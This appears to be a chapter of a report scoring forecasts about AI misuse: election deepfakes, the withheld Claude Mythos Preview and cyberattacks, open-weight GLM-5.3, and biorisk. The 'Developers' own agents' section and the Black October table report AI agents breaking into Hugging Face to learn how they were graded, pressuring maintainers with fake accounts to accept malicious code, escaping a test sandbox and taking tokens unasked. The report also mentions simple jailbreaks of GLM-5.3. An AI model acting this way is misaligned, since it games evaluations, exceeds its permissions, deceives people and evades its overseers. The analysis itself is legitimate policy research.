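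In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris in Detroit was an AI fake. In Britain, a parliamentary candidate's profile picture looked edited, and people claimed that he did not exist. He was real, and Stockwell reports that he received online abuse because of the rumour.

Several experiments have tried to measure the effect.

- In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published a study in which about 2,000 British adults watched versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The fake left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less.
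- In a small German experiment by Teresa Weikmann and colleagues, which Simon and Altay describe, people who saw a deepfake found all types of media less credible afterwards, even once they knew the clip was fake. They saw only one short clip, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.
- Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults real political scandals, some followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video.

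The American result suggests that video was still hard to deny, but the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before most people had seen a convincing AI video. The same denial might work better now. Checking for fakes has not become much easier. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that when the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-made images, sound or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

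General distrust is a plausible harm with some experimental support, but no study has shown a lasting fall in trust that it could attribute to AI. Trust in news and politicians was already low in many countries, for many other reasons. The low counts of fakes don't rule out this harm. But even if it occurred, it would not confirm the 2024 forecasts, which were mostly about fakes that would mislead voters and upset results.

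### The five questions

The first column scores the concern about elections that Murati expressed on OpenAI's behalf, and the second scores the strongest public forecasts for 2024, such as Jourová's and the Washington Post's. The table omits Google's and Microsoft's warnings because they were not specifically about elections.

| Question | OpenAI on Sora | Public forecasts for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
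| Kind of harm | Yes: deceptive AI content in elections | Yes: deceptive AI content in elections |
| Actor | Cannot tell: Murati named none | Cannot tell: they mostly named none |
| Timing | Yes: within a year, though it had already begun | Yes: during 2024 |
| Magnitude | Cannot tell: she gave no size | No: no study found a changed result |
| Link to Sora | Partly: other companies' generators | Partly: other companies' generators |

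The answer of "no" on magnitude is firmer here than for GPT-2, because several independent groups looked for the predicted effect during the elections. It applies only to 2024. Campaigns spent thousands of times more on AI advertisements in 2026, and research on whether those advertisements worked has barely begun.

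## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: the forecast of a wave of cyberattacks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it would not release the model to the public. In the company's tests, it was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the members.

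Most earlier warnings about withheld models concerned deception. When Hugh Zhang urged OpenAI to publish GPT-2 in 2019, he still accepted restrictions on destructive technologies. Software that breaks into computers is closer to a destructive technology, since an attack on a hospital's records can succeed even if the staff are sceptical. Even by Zhang's reasoning, Anthropic had a better case for withholding its model than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2.

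### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and patches

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do things its makers never intended, such as handing over private files. An exploit is a working way to use that mistake, and a patch is an update that fixes it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that a hacker knows about but the software's maker does not, so users have had zero days to prepare.

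After a patch comes out, people stay exposed until they install it, and attackers can learn from the patch that older copies have a flaw. Researchers who find a vulnerability therefore tell the maker privately first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention of publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch is ready.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into a complete attack, and this was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

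### From "severe" to "chaos"

In its announcement, Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread to other developers, perhaps including some with no commitment to safety. It also warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The prediction about spread is fairly specific, but the warning is hard to test because "could" is consistent with any outcome and Anthropic didn't say how large the harm would be or when it would come.

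Other people went further, and Nathan Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) collects some of their statements. On 9 April Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that the model would give attackers zero-days for essentially all the software on Earth and that "it would be chaos". The next day Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it.

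On 28 April, Chmura (2026) made a narrower forecast in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. She expected attackers to exploit a growing number of known but unpatched vulnerabilities in widely used software over the following months, raising the risk of large disruptions and data breaches. This forecast is the easiest to check because she specified a kind of flaw, a direction of change and a rough period.

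Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes views on the possible damage ranging from hundreds of billions (presumably of dollars) to the claim that small open models could do similar things with the right setup.

Wiblin and Mowshowitz predicted what would happen if attackers had Mythos Preview itself in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic predicted what would happen once other developers had caught up. Because Anthropic did not release the model, only Anthropic's forecast can be tested directly.

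### The sceptics, and Epoch AI's review

Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model found vulnerabilities better than other models did. He also objected that Anthropic published totals without the details needed to check them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model soon after the announcement. It found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security and was more capable than earlier models. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI's practice networks had no defenders watching for intruders, which a bank's network would have.

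Wiblin answered the charge of alarmism in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put himself at "50/50" on that question. His estimate is unusually clear for this subject, but it concerns the model's ability, not the predicted harm.

The research group Epoch AI published the most careful assessment, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on 11 June 2026. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and plotted the models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered just as good, was two to three months ahead. The disagreement arose partly because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the early one scored close to GPT-5.5.

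Most of those tests measure exploitation. To assess how well the model finds flaws, Epoch AI had to rely on results from companies that had access to it. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase could reflect more searching as well as a leap in the model's ability. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use to the programme, and a company that suddenly searches far more will find more flaws even with an older model.

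Tests on curl, a code library for transferring data, support that doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding vulnerabilities than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so the result can't show how the model performs on ordinary code.

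Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting software flaws was real but the jump in finding them was uncertain. Schneier's criticism was about finding flaws and Anthropic's warning was mainly about exploiting them, so the two are partly compatible.

### Ten thousand flaws and seventy-five patches

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May. About 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

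Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. For these projects, it reported what happened after the model flagged a possible flaw.

| Stage (open-source software, by 22 May) | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
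| Real and as serious as estimated | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked, so that row isn't a simple subset of the one above it.

About nine in ten of the reported flaws that were checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same share holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws the model rated as serious would be. Maintainers had patched 75 serious flaws. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

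Schneier found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched. This was probably because most of the reports were less than 90 days old and volunteers had to write each patch. His remark also applies better to open-source projects than to the partners, who were fixing their own products. The security company Palo Alto Networks, for instance, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release.

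His complaint about missing details has proved more accurate. After five months, the security firm VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public ledger of findings with the claim that 421 of them had been fixed. The main ledger listed 82 vulnerabilities with an official identification number, a CVE, while a separate list that should have matched it had 70. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a notice, which may explain some of the gap. VulnCheck considers AI tools very valuable for finding vulnerabilities, but outsiders can't confirm from the ledger how much safer Glasswing has made open-source software.

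Glasswing thus gave defenders a head start, which was larger for big companies than for volunteer projects. Its value depended on how long attackers would have to wait for a model with similar abilities.

### A public version under another name

In May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. It promised a general release once it had such safeguards, and meanwhile extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

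Anthropic released the next model in the series, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners on 9 June. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, feared this might lead to broader restrictions. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, then Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

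According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed the Claude Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities more widely, with safeguards that block or limit answers in risky areas. Fable 5 was publicly available by mid-August. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model, but Fable should refuse to help with exploits. Vetted security teams can apply for access to Mythos, which will help with them.

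In April, Anthropic relied on keeping a dangerous model away from the public. By the autumn it was selling stronger models to the public and relying on their safeguards. On one test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time. Opus 5.5, another Claude model, succeeded 68% of the time when testers switched off its safeguards, though the tasks may have changed between the two tests. If someone found a reliable way around those safeguards, the restriction on Mythos Preview would no longer protect anybody.

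Competitors also caught up. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat even Mythos 5 on key tests. It also reported that researchers could already find many of the bugs without such models, which were often expensive and hard to get. OpenAI also restricted its most capable cyber models to registered organisations, so a criminal could not simply buy access.

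### GLM-5.3: a comparable model for anyone to download

The Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned the model was so good at exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model.

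Two weeks is long enough for a few partners to run tests, but a staged release that short could hardly have let defenders prepare, because patching one serious flaw takes two weeks on average.

The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.1% that *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives for Mythos Preview. The scores are of little use for comparing the two models, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning the best models are already near the maximum score.

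Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on a harder test. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues announced on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The difference could easily be due to chance.

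Anthropic had an interest in finding that these abilities had spread, because it competes with Z.ai and had already predicted that they would. But independent testers mostly agree that Z.ai's model, GLM-5.3, is strong. In September the US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, so it may match Mythos Preview at building exploits but be weaker at carrying out a whole attack.

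Fasano and colleagues also used simple methods to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against safeguarded Claude models. This result matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through an online service, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. By October, companies were selling access to other open models with their refusals removed.

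The spread that Anthropic forecast therefore happened in under five months. The same release made it possible to test the company's warning about the consequences.

### "More or less fine"

On 6 October, Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, wrote that people who feared open models had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong". He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have clearly increased, but he saw this as an acceleration rather than a new kind of risk.

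The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) had given reasons to expect this in July, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argued that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants by traditional means, so another supply of zero-days adds little for such a team. He also pointed out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack. AI had been able to help write deceptive messages for years, and attackers had not completely changed how they worked.

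An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build one that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but Lambert notes that a criminal would still have to lead people to it. However many exploits attackers have, they must also avoid detection and turn access into money. Propagandists who could generate unlimited text similarly still had to find readers.

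But the test was weaker than Lambert made it sound because it covered only a month. Attackers need time to adopt a tool, and a careful intruder may stay hidden for longer than that. The absence of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is also weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model because, as with GPT-2, the developer has no record of what people do when they run the weights themselves.

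Attackers who got GLM-5.3 at the end of August faced software that defenders had been repairing since April. An up-to-date copy of Firefox, for example, no longer had the 271 flaws that Mozilla had fixed. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, criminals and Mozilla would have started looking for flaws on the same day. A quiet September therefore fits equally well with Lambert's view that an April release would have been fine and with Glasswing having worked.

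The small number of open-source patches counts somewhat in Lambert's favour. In May, thousands of probable flaws in widely used code were still unpatched, and many may have remained in September for GLM-5.3 to find. If criminals had lacked only new exploits, one might have expected some sign of the predicted attacks fairly soon.

### Black October

In the second half of October, software makers disclosed a run of critical vulnerabilities and several organisations reported break-ins. Commentators called it "Black October". The phrase covers different kinds of events, including flaws that researchers found before criminals did, attacks by people, and AI agents doing things nobody had asked for. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) reports that some of the month's incidents came from human error.

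The most serious disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws were about ten years old, and researchers found them with the help of AI models. On 21 October CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had not yet seen anyone exploit them. On 26 October it added them to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are using and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems.

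This case closely fits Chmura's April forecast. The flaws were public, many sites had not repaired them, and attackers moved within days. But she predicted an increase, which one case cannot show. The 70% figure is the share of sites that use PHP, not the share that were attacked or suffered losses.

AI's part differed from case to case.

| October event | Who acted | What is known of AI's part |
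|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Researchers found the flaws; attackers then used them | AI helped with the discovery. CISA's listing shows that attacks occurred, not how attackers prepared them |
| An attack from late September to early October | A hacker | The hacker used ARTEX, an AI agent for testing a network's defences |
| Suspected theft at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Suspected hackers | Unclear when the news broke on 29 October |
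| Vote counts from a Georgia state website | A Claude model in use at Anthropic | The model fetched public totals without being asked |
| Tokens taken from a cryptocurrency wallet | An OpenAI research agent | The agent took them to pay for a coding task; they had little real value |

Of these, the ARTEX case is the clearest example of what people had feared in April, a person using an AI tool to attack others. In the PHP2Shell case, AI helped the defenders by finding the flaws, and the attacks that followed may or may not have involved AI. The use of AI to find the flaws is not enough to count the case as an AI attack.

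The largest suspected losses were at Binance, which paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert was reluctant to treat this as evidence, because criminals had been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years before any such model existed. To link any theft to AI, investigators would need to show what tools the thieves used.

Much of the other known burden fell on people who run and repair software. Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were under strain, and he took the strain as a sign that the system was working. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Fortune that AI had made old vulnerabilities cheaper to find and exploit but had not sped up defence. He and other experts thought the imbalance could be temporary, since AI might eventually install patches automatically.

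### Lambert changes his wording

On 25 October Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) linked to the security report of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, and to an update that the PHP flaws had not yet caused a disaster. CISA reported active attacks the next day.

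Five days after the podcast, he published a longer reconsideration. He largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and reminded readers that he was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He thought people who already expected a difficult period might still call it fine, but others would find that the word understated what was coming. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had spoken of a new period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

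He thought Mowshowitz's statement was among the more reasonable of the April statements he quoted. He wrote that the "chaos" had arrived in a limited form, but so far only for those who run large digital products.

His revision is fair, but Black October did not disprove what he wrote on 6 October. None of the cases above shows an attacker using GLM-5.3, and he had expected more incidents if such a model became public. More importantly, his "more or less fine" and Anthropic's "could be severe" can describe the same events. After a year with billions in extra repair costs and several large thefts, but no failure of hospitals or power grids, both could say they had been right. Neither had said how many attacks, or how much damage, would show which forecast was right.

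### Developers' own agents as attackers

The April forecasts focused on criminals, hostile states and careless developers who might release a model, and less on AI agents that cause damage while their developers are testing them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI agents had also attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

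A similar incident involved Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic's restricted series. During AISI's testing in July, an agent that could not solve its task within the rules tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainers refused, and AISI says no harm resulted.

In April, CFR reported that Mythos Preview had escaped from its closed test environment, connected to the internet and posted about how it had escaped.

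Withholding a model from the public does not prevent this kind of damage, which happens before release or among approved testers. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant, told Fortune that developers should test such models only on machines with no internet connection. AISI has since said it will test them this way until it has stronger controls.

### What would count as a wave

The CyberScoop opinion article *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) states that predictions of AI-powered attacks "seem to be coming true" this year. Checking this claim requires counts of attacks, but the most striking figures from 2026 don't measure the number of attacks.

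Epoch AI measured a rise in recorded vulnerabilities in the spring, and the rise continued into October. It reflects how many flaws people found. Defenders found most of the flaws in the Glasswing figures and could then repair them. When a company fixes 271 flaws in one version of its browser, it adds 271 to the count, which makes the problem look larger even though the company's users are safer. The count should eventually fall as fewer old flaws remain to be found.

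CISA's catalogue is more relevant because it lists only flaws that attackers have used. But a flaw gets one entry whether attackers used it against one company or a million websites. More entries in 2026 than in 2025 would support Chmura's forecast but wouldn't show that losses had grown. If defenders publish three times as many flaws, criminals may also switch to the new ones without attacking more often.

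The closest measures of harm would be the amount of money lost and the number of ransomware victims, whose files criminals lock until they pay. Both also need a baseline, because losses reported to the FBI were already growing by more than 20% every year before attackers could have used a model like Mythos Preview. A 25% rise in 2026 would therefore be ordinary, but a doubling would be unusual, particularly if most of the growth came after GLM-5.3's weights appeared at the end of August.

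Even then, investigators would have to distinguish AI-assisted attacks from the rest. They can sometimes do this when attackers use an AI company's service or leave their tools behind, as the ARTEX case suggests. When attackers use open-weight models, investigators will often have to infer AI use from the speed or number of attacks, which is easy to get wrong when people already expect AI to be responsible.

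### The five questions

The answers in the first column assess Anthropic's April warning about the fallout. Those in the second assess the stronger versions by Wiblin and Mowshowitz, with GLM-5.3 as a substitute for a leaked Mythos Preview. All the answers are based on events through the end of October 2026.

| Question | Anthropic | Wiblin and Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Yes: attacks with AI tools | Yes: attacks with AI tools |
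| Actor | Cannot tell: only developers not committed to safety, in general terms | Partly: a hacker in the ARTEX case, but many attackers are unidentified (provisional) |
| Timing | Yes: within seven months | Yes: within seven months |
| Magnitude | Cannot tell: no figure (provisional) | No: serious disruption, but no general disaster (provisional) |
| Link to Mythos Preview | Cannot tell: no serious attack publicly tied to GLM-5.3 by 6 October (provisional) | Cannot tell: the same (provisional) |

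The "yes" on kind of harm is weak evidence for the forecast, because people were already attacking computers with AI tools before April 2026. The answers on timing are weak for the same reason.

The answers on magnitude are the most likely to change. Anthropic's twelve-month period ends on 7 April 2027, and the FBI has not yet published its figures for 2026. Attackers will also have another strong open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer promised to release the weights by 4 November. An investigation that traced a major theft or a shutdown of public services to an open model would change the second column's "no" to at least "partly". If the patches spread and losses grow no faster than before, the "no" will be much better supported, but Glasswing may have helped limit the losses.

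## Forecasts that gave a probability, a date or a bet

Most warnings about AI misuse came without numbers, but a few people gave a probability, set a deadline or placed a bet. This makes their confidence easier to judge, but most of their forecasts are about something other than the harm that led a developer to withhold a model.

### A bet paid in cocktails

In 2018, the year before GPT-2, a group of AI researchers bet on whether, by the end of the year, someone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that got more than two million views before it was debunked. The stakes were cocktails, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018). Tim Hwang, who organised the bet and directed a Harvard-MIT initiative on the ethics of AI, wondered why nobody had used the technology this way already.

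The "no" side won. In mid-December 2018, Hwang wrote in Undark's *How worried should we be about deepfakes* that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterm elections. A Washington Post article that Valley News carried in June 2019 reported that AI-generated videos had yet to cause a political scandal in the United States, so it seems that no case emerged later either.

The terms were much clearer than those of most release warnings, but nobody would have known to count a fake that fooled everybody.

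The bettors gave no probabilities, but their stakes suggest a range. If both kinds of drink are worth the same, a rational "yes" bettor thinks the chance is at least 50%, and a rational "no" bettor thinks it is at most 50%. Their Brier scores (the squared error described earlier) are then 0.25 or worse for "yes" and 0.25 or better for "no". This is a rough estimate, since people may also bet a cocktail for fun.

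Hwang was doubtful mainly because he thought propagandists choose the cheapest method that works. He pointed to a clip the White House had shared, which someone had apparently just sped up to make a CNN reporter seem to assault an intern. Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 elections. Hwang also expected press coverage of deepfakes to put the public on guard, and a few months later Zhang expected the same for generated text. That seems too optimistic, given the readers who trusted GPT-2's news stories. Hwang bet against deepfakes making a "significant appearance" in the 2020 elections too, but did not define "significant".

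### The forecasters OpenAI recruited for GPT-4

OpenAI feared that launching GPT-4 would make developers race each other, lower their safety standards and build powerful systems sooner. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, calls this acceleration risk. Before the release in March 2023, OpenAI recruited forecasters to estimate it, choosing them for their records in forecasting competitions rather than for their knowledge of AI.

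OpenAI asked the forecasters how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait another six. It also noted that recent launches had shown that keeping quiet has a limited effect when people can easily use a new ability, probably referring to ChatGPT.

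The report gives neither the indicators nor the probabilities, so outsiders can't score the forecasts. Even if it had, they could have scored only the forecasts for the launch date OpenAI chose. Suppose a forecaster had given a 40% chance that a rival would match GPT-4 within a year if OpenAI launched in March, and a 25% chance if it launched in September. OpenAI launched in March, so outsiders could score the 40% forecast. They couldn't check the 15-point difference, which is what OpenAI needed to know, because nobody can find out what would have happened after a September launch.

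Any forecast about the effect of withholding a model has this problem. A company could partly address it by collecting such forecasts for many launches and checking how accurate they were for the options it chose. OpenAI called its method experimental.

### Biological risk with and without AI

The most detailed numerical forecasts about AI misuse concern biology. According to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments) between December 2024 and February 2025. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

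The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answer as 0.3%. The experts then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained a particular ability by early 2026. In one, a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the probability in that scenario at 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters' estimates were similar.

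Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, OpenAI's o3 had done it.

A forecaster whose median date is after 2030 gives the event at most a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030. Since it did happen, the Brier score for that deadline is 0.25 or worse. The score is much worse for a nearer deadline, and a forecaster who gave a 5% chance of it happening by April 2025 would score (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90.

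Part of the participants' error was underestimating what models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, while o3 got 43.8% on the whole test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. Beating a typical individual is easier than matching the best team, but models were clearly closer to matching the best team than the participants thought.

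### Why the harm forecast is still open

This forecast was badly wrong, but it concerned what a model could do on a test. The forecast of harm is for 2028, so nobody can score it yet.

Even in 2029 the result will tell us little about which of the two estimates was better.

| Estimate for 2028 | Score if no such epidemic occurs | Score if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 |
| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970 |

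If no epidemic occurs, both scores are nearly perfect. Waiting longer would not help much. Over fifty years, the chance of no such epidemic would be 47% if the true risk were 1.5% a year and 86% if it were 0.3%. Policymakers may care a lot about a fivefold increase in a small risk, but they can't wait for outcomes to confirm it.

The same study has a rare numerical forecast about the value of withholding weights. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase, when they also assumed that governments required the most advanced models to keep their weights closed, that developers protected those models against attempts to get around their safeguards, and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts judged these measures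 as a package, so we can't tell how much closed weights alone would contribute. The closed-weights measure is not in place, since strong models such as GLM-5.3 are available to download.

### A laboratory trial, and what forecasters expected of it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested people on doing experiments rather than answering questions about them. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks attempting tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

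Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI got further through most of the individual steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

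FRI had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares those predictions with what happened.

| Median forecast of people completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
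| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts are shares of participants, not probabilities of an event, so a Brier score doesn't apply. They were off by 5 percentage points for the internet group and 22 for the AI group. The forecast of 27% for the AI group meant about 21 people would succeed, and four did. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to be sure.

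Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a virology test and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. This matters for the 1.5% estimate because the experts who gave it treated a high test score as a sign of practical danger.

The second panel did not forecast the fivefold increase in risk that the first panel expected if a model matched top virologists on the test. Its forecasters answered after o3 had done so, and their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, when the first panel's forecast would suggest something near 1.5%. Their estimate was lower even though the definition was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. However, the panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result.

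After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. They expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. Funding those trials would be a cheap way to check the predictions.

### Questions with later deadlines

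The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site that has since closed, asked whether human bioengineering would cause a major disease outbreak before 2030. Its *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of 7% in late 2025, or about 1.7% a year if spread evenly over the remaining time. That is well above FRI's medians, but the RAND question also counted outbreaks among animals and plants, so the two groups may not disagree much.

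For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, weeks after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Some of those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision as a sign that models had become dangerous enough to warrant one. Other experts thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

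The US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models on 12 June, two days after the survey closed. The ban did not count, because forecasters can only be scored on the question's wording, which covered first releases, and these models were already out. It was still close to what the question was meant to capture, since a government had restricted a model on short notice.

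The experts also predicted the cybercrime losses that victims would report to the FBI, which were $20.9 billion in 2025.

| Year | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts are among the most useful in this field because an agency already publishes the number they predict every year. The slow forecast for 2026 is a 20% increase, which would be small by recent standards. The rapid forecast is a 48% increase, about the same as in 2022. A total near $31 billion would be some evidence that AI is adding to cybercrime.

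### A hundred to one against GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with open weights on 16 June 2026. One bettor gave odds of 100 to 1 that it would score below Mythos Preview in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. A bettor who risks $100 to win $1 makes money on average only if the chance of winning is above 99% (100/101).

The test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, and that no model before Mythos Preview had completed it.

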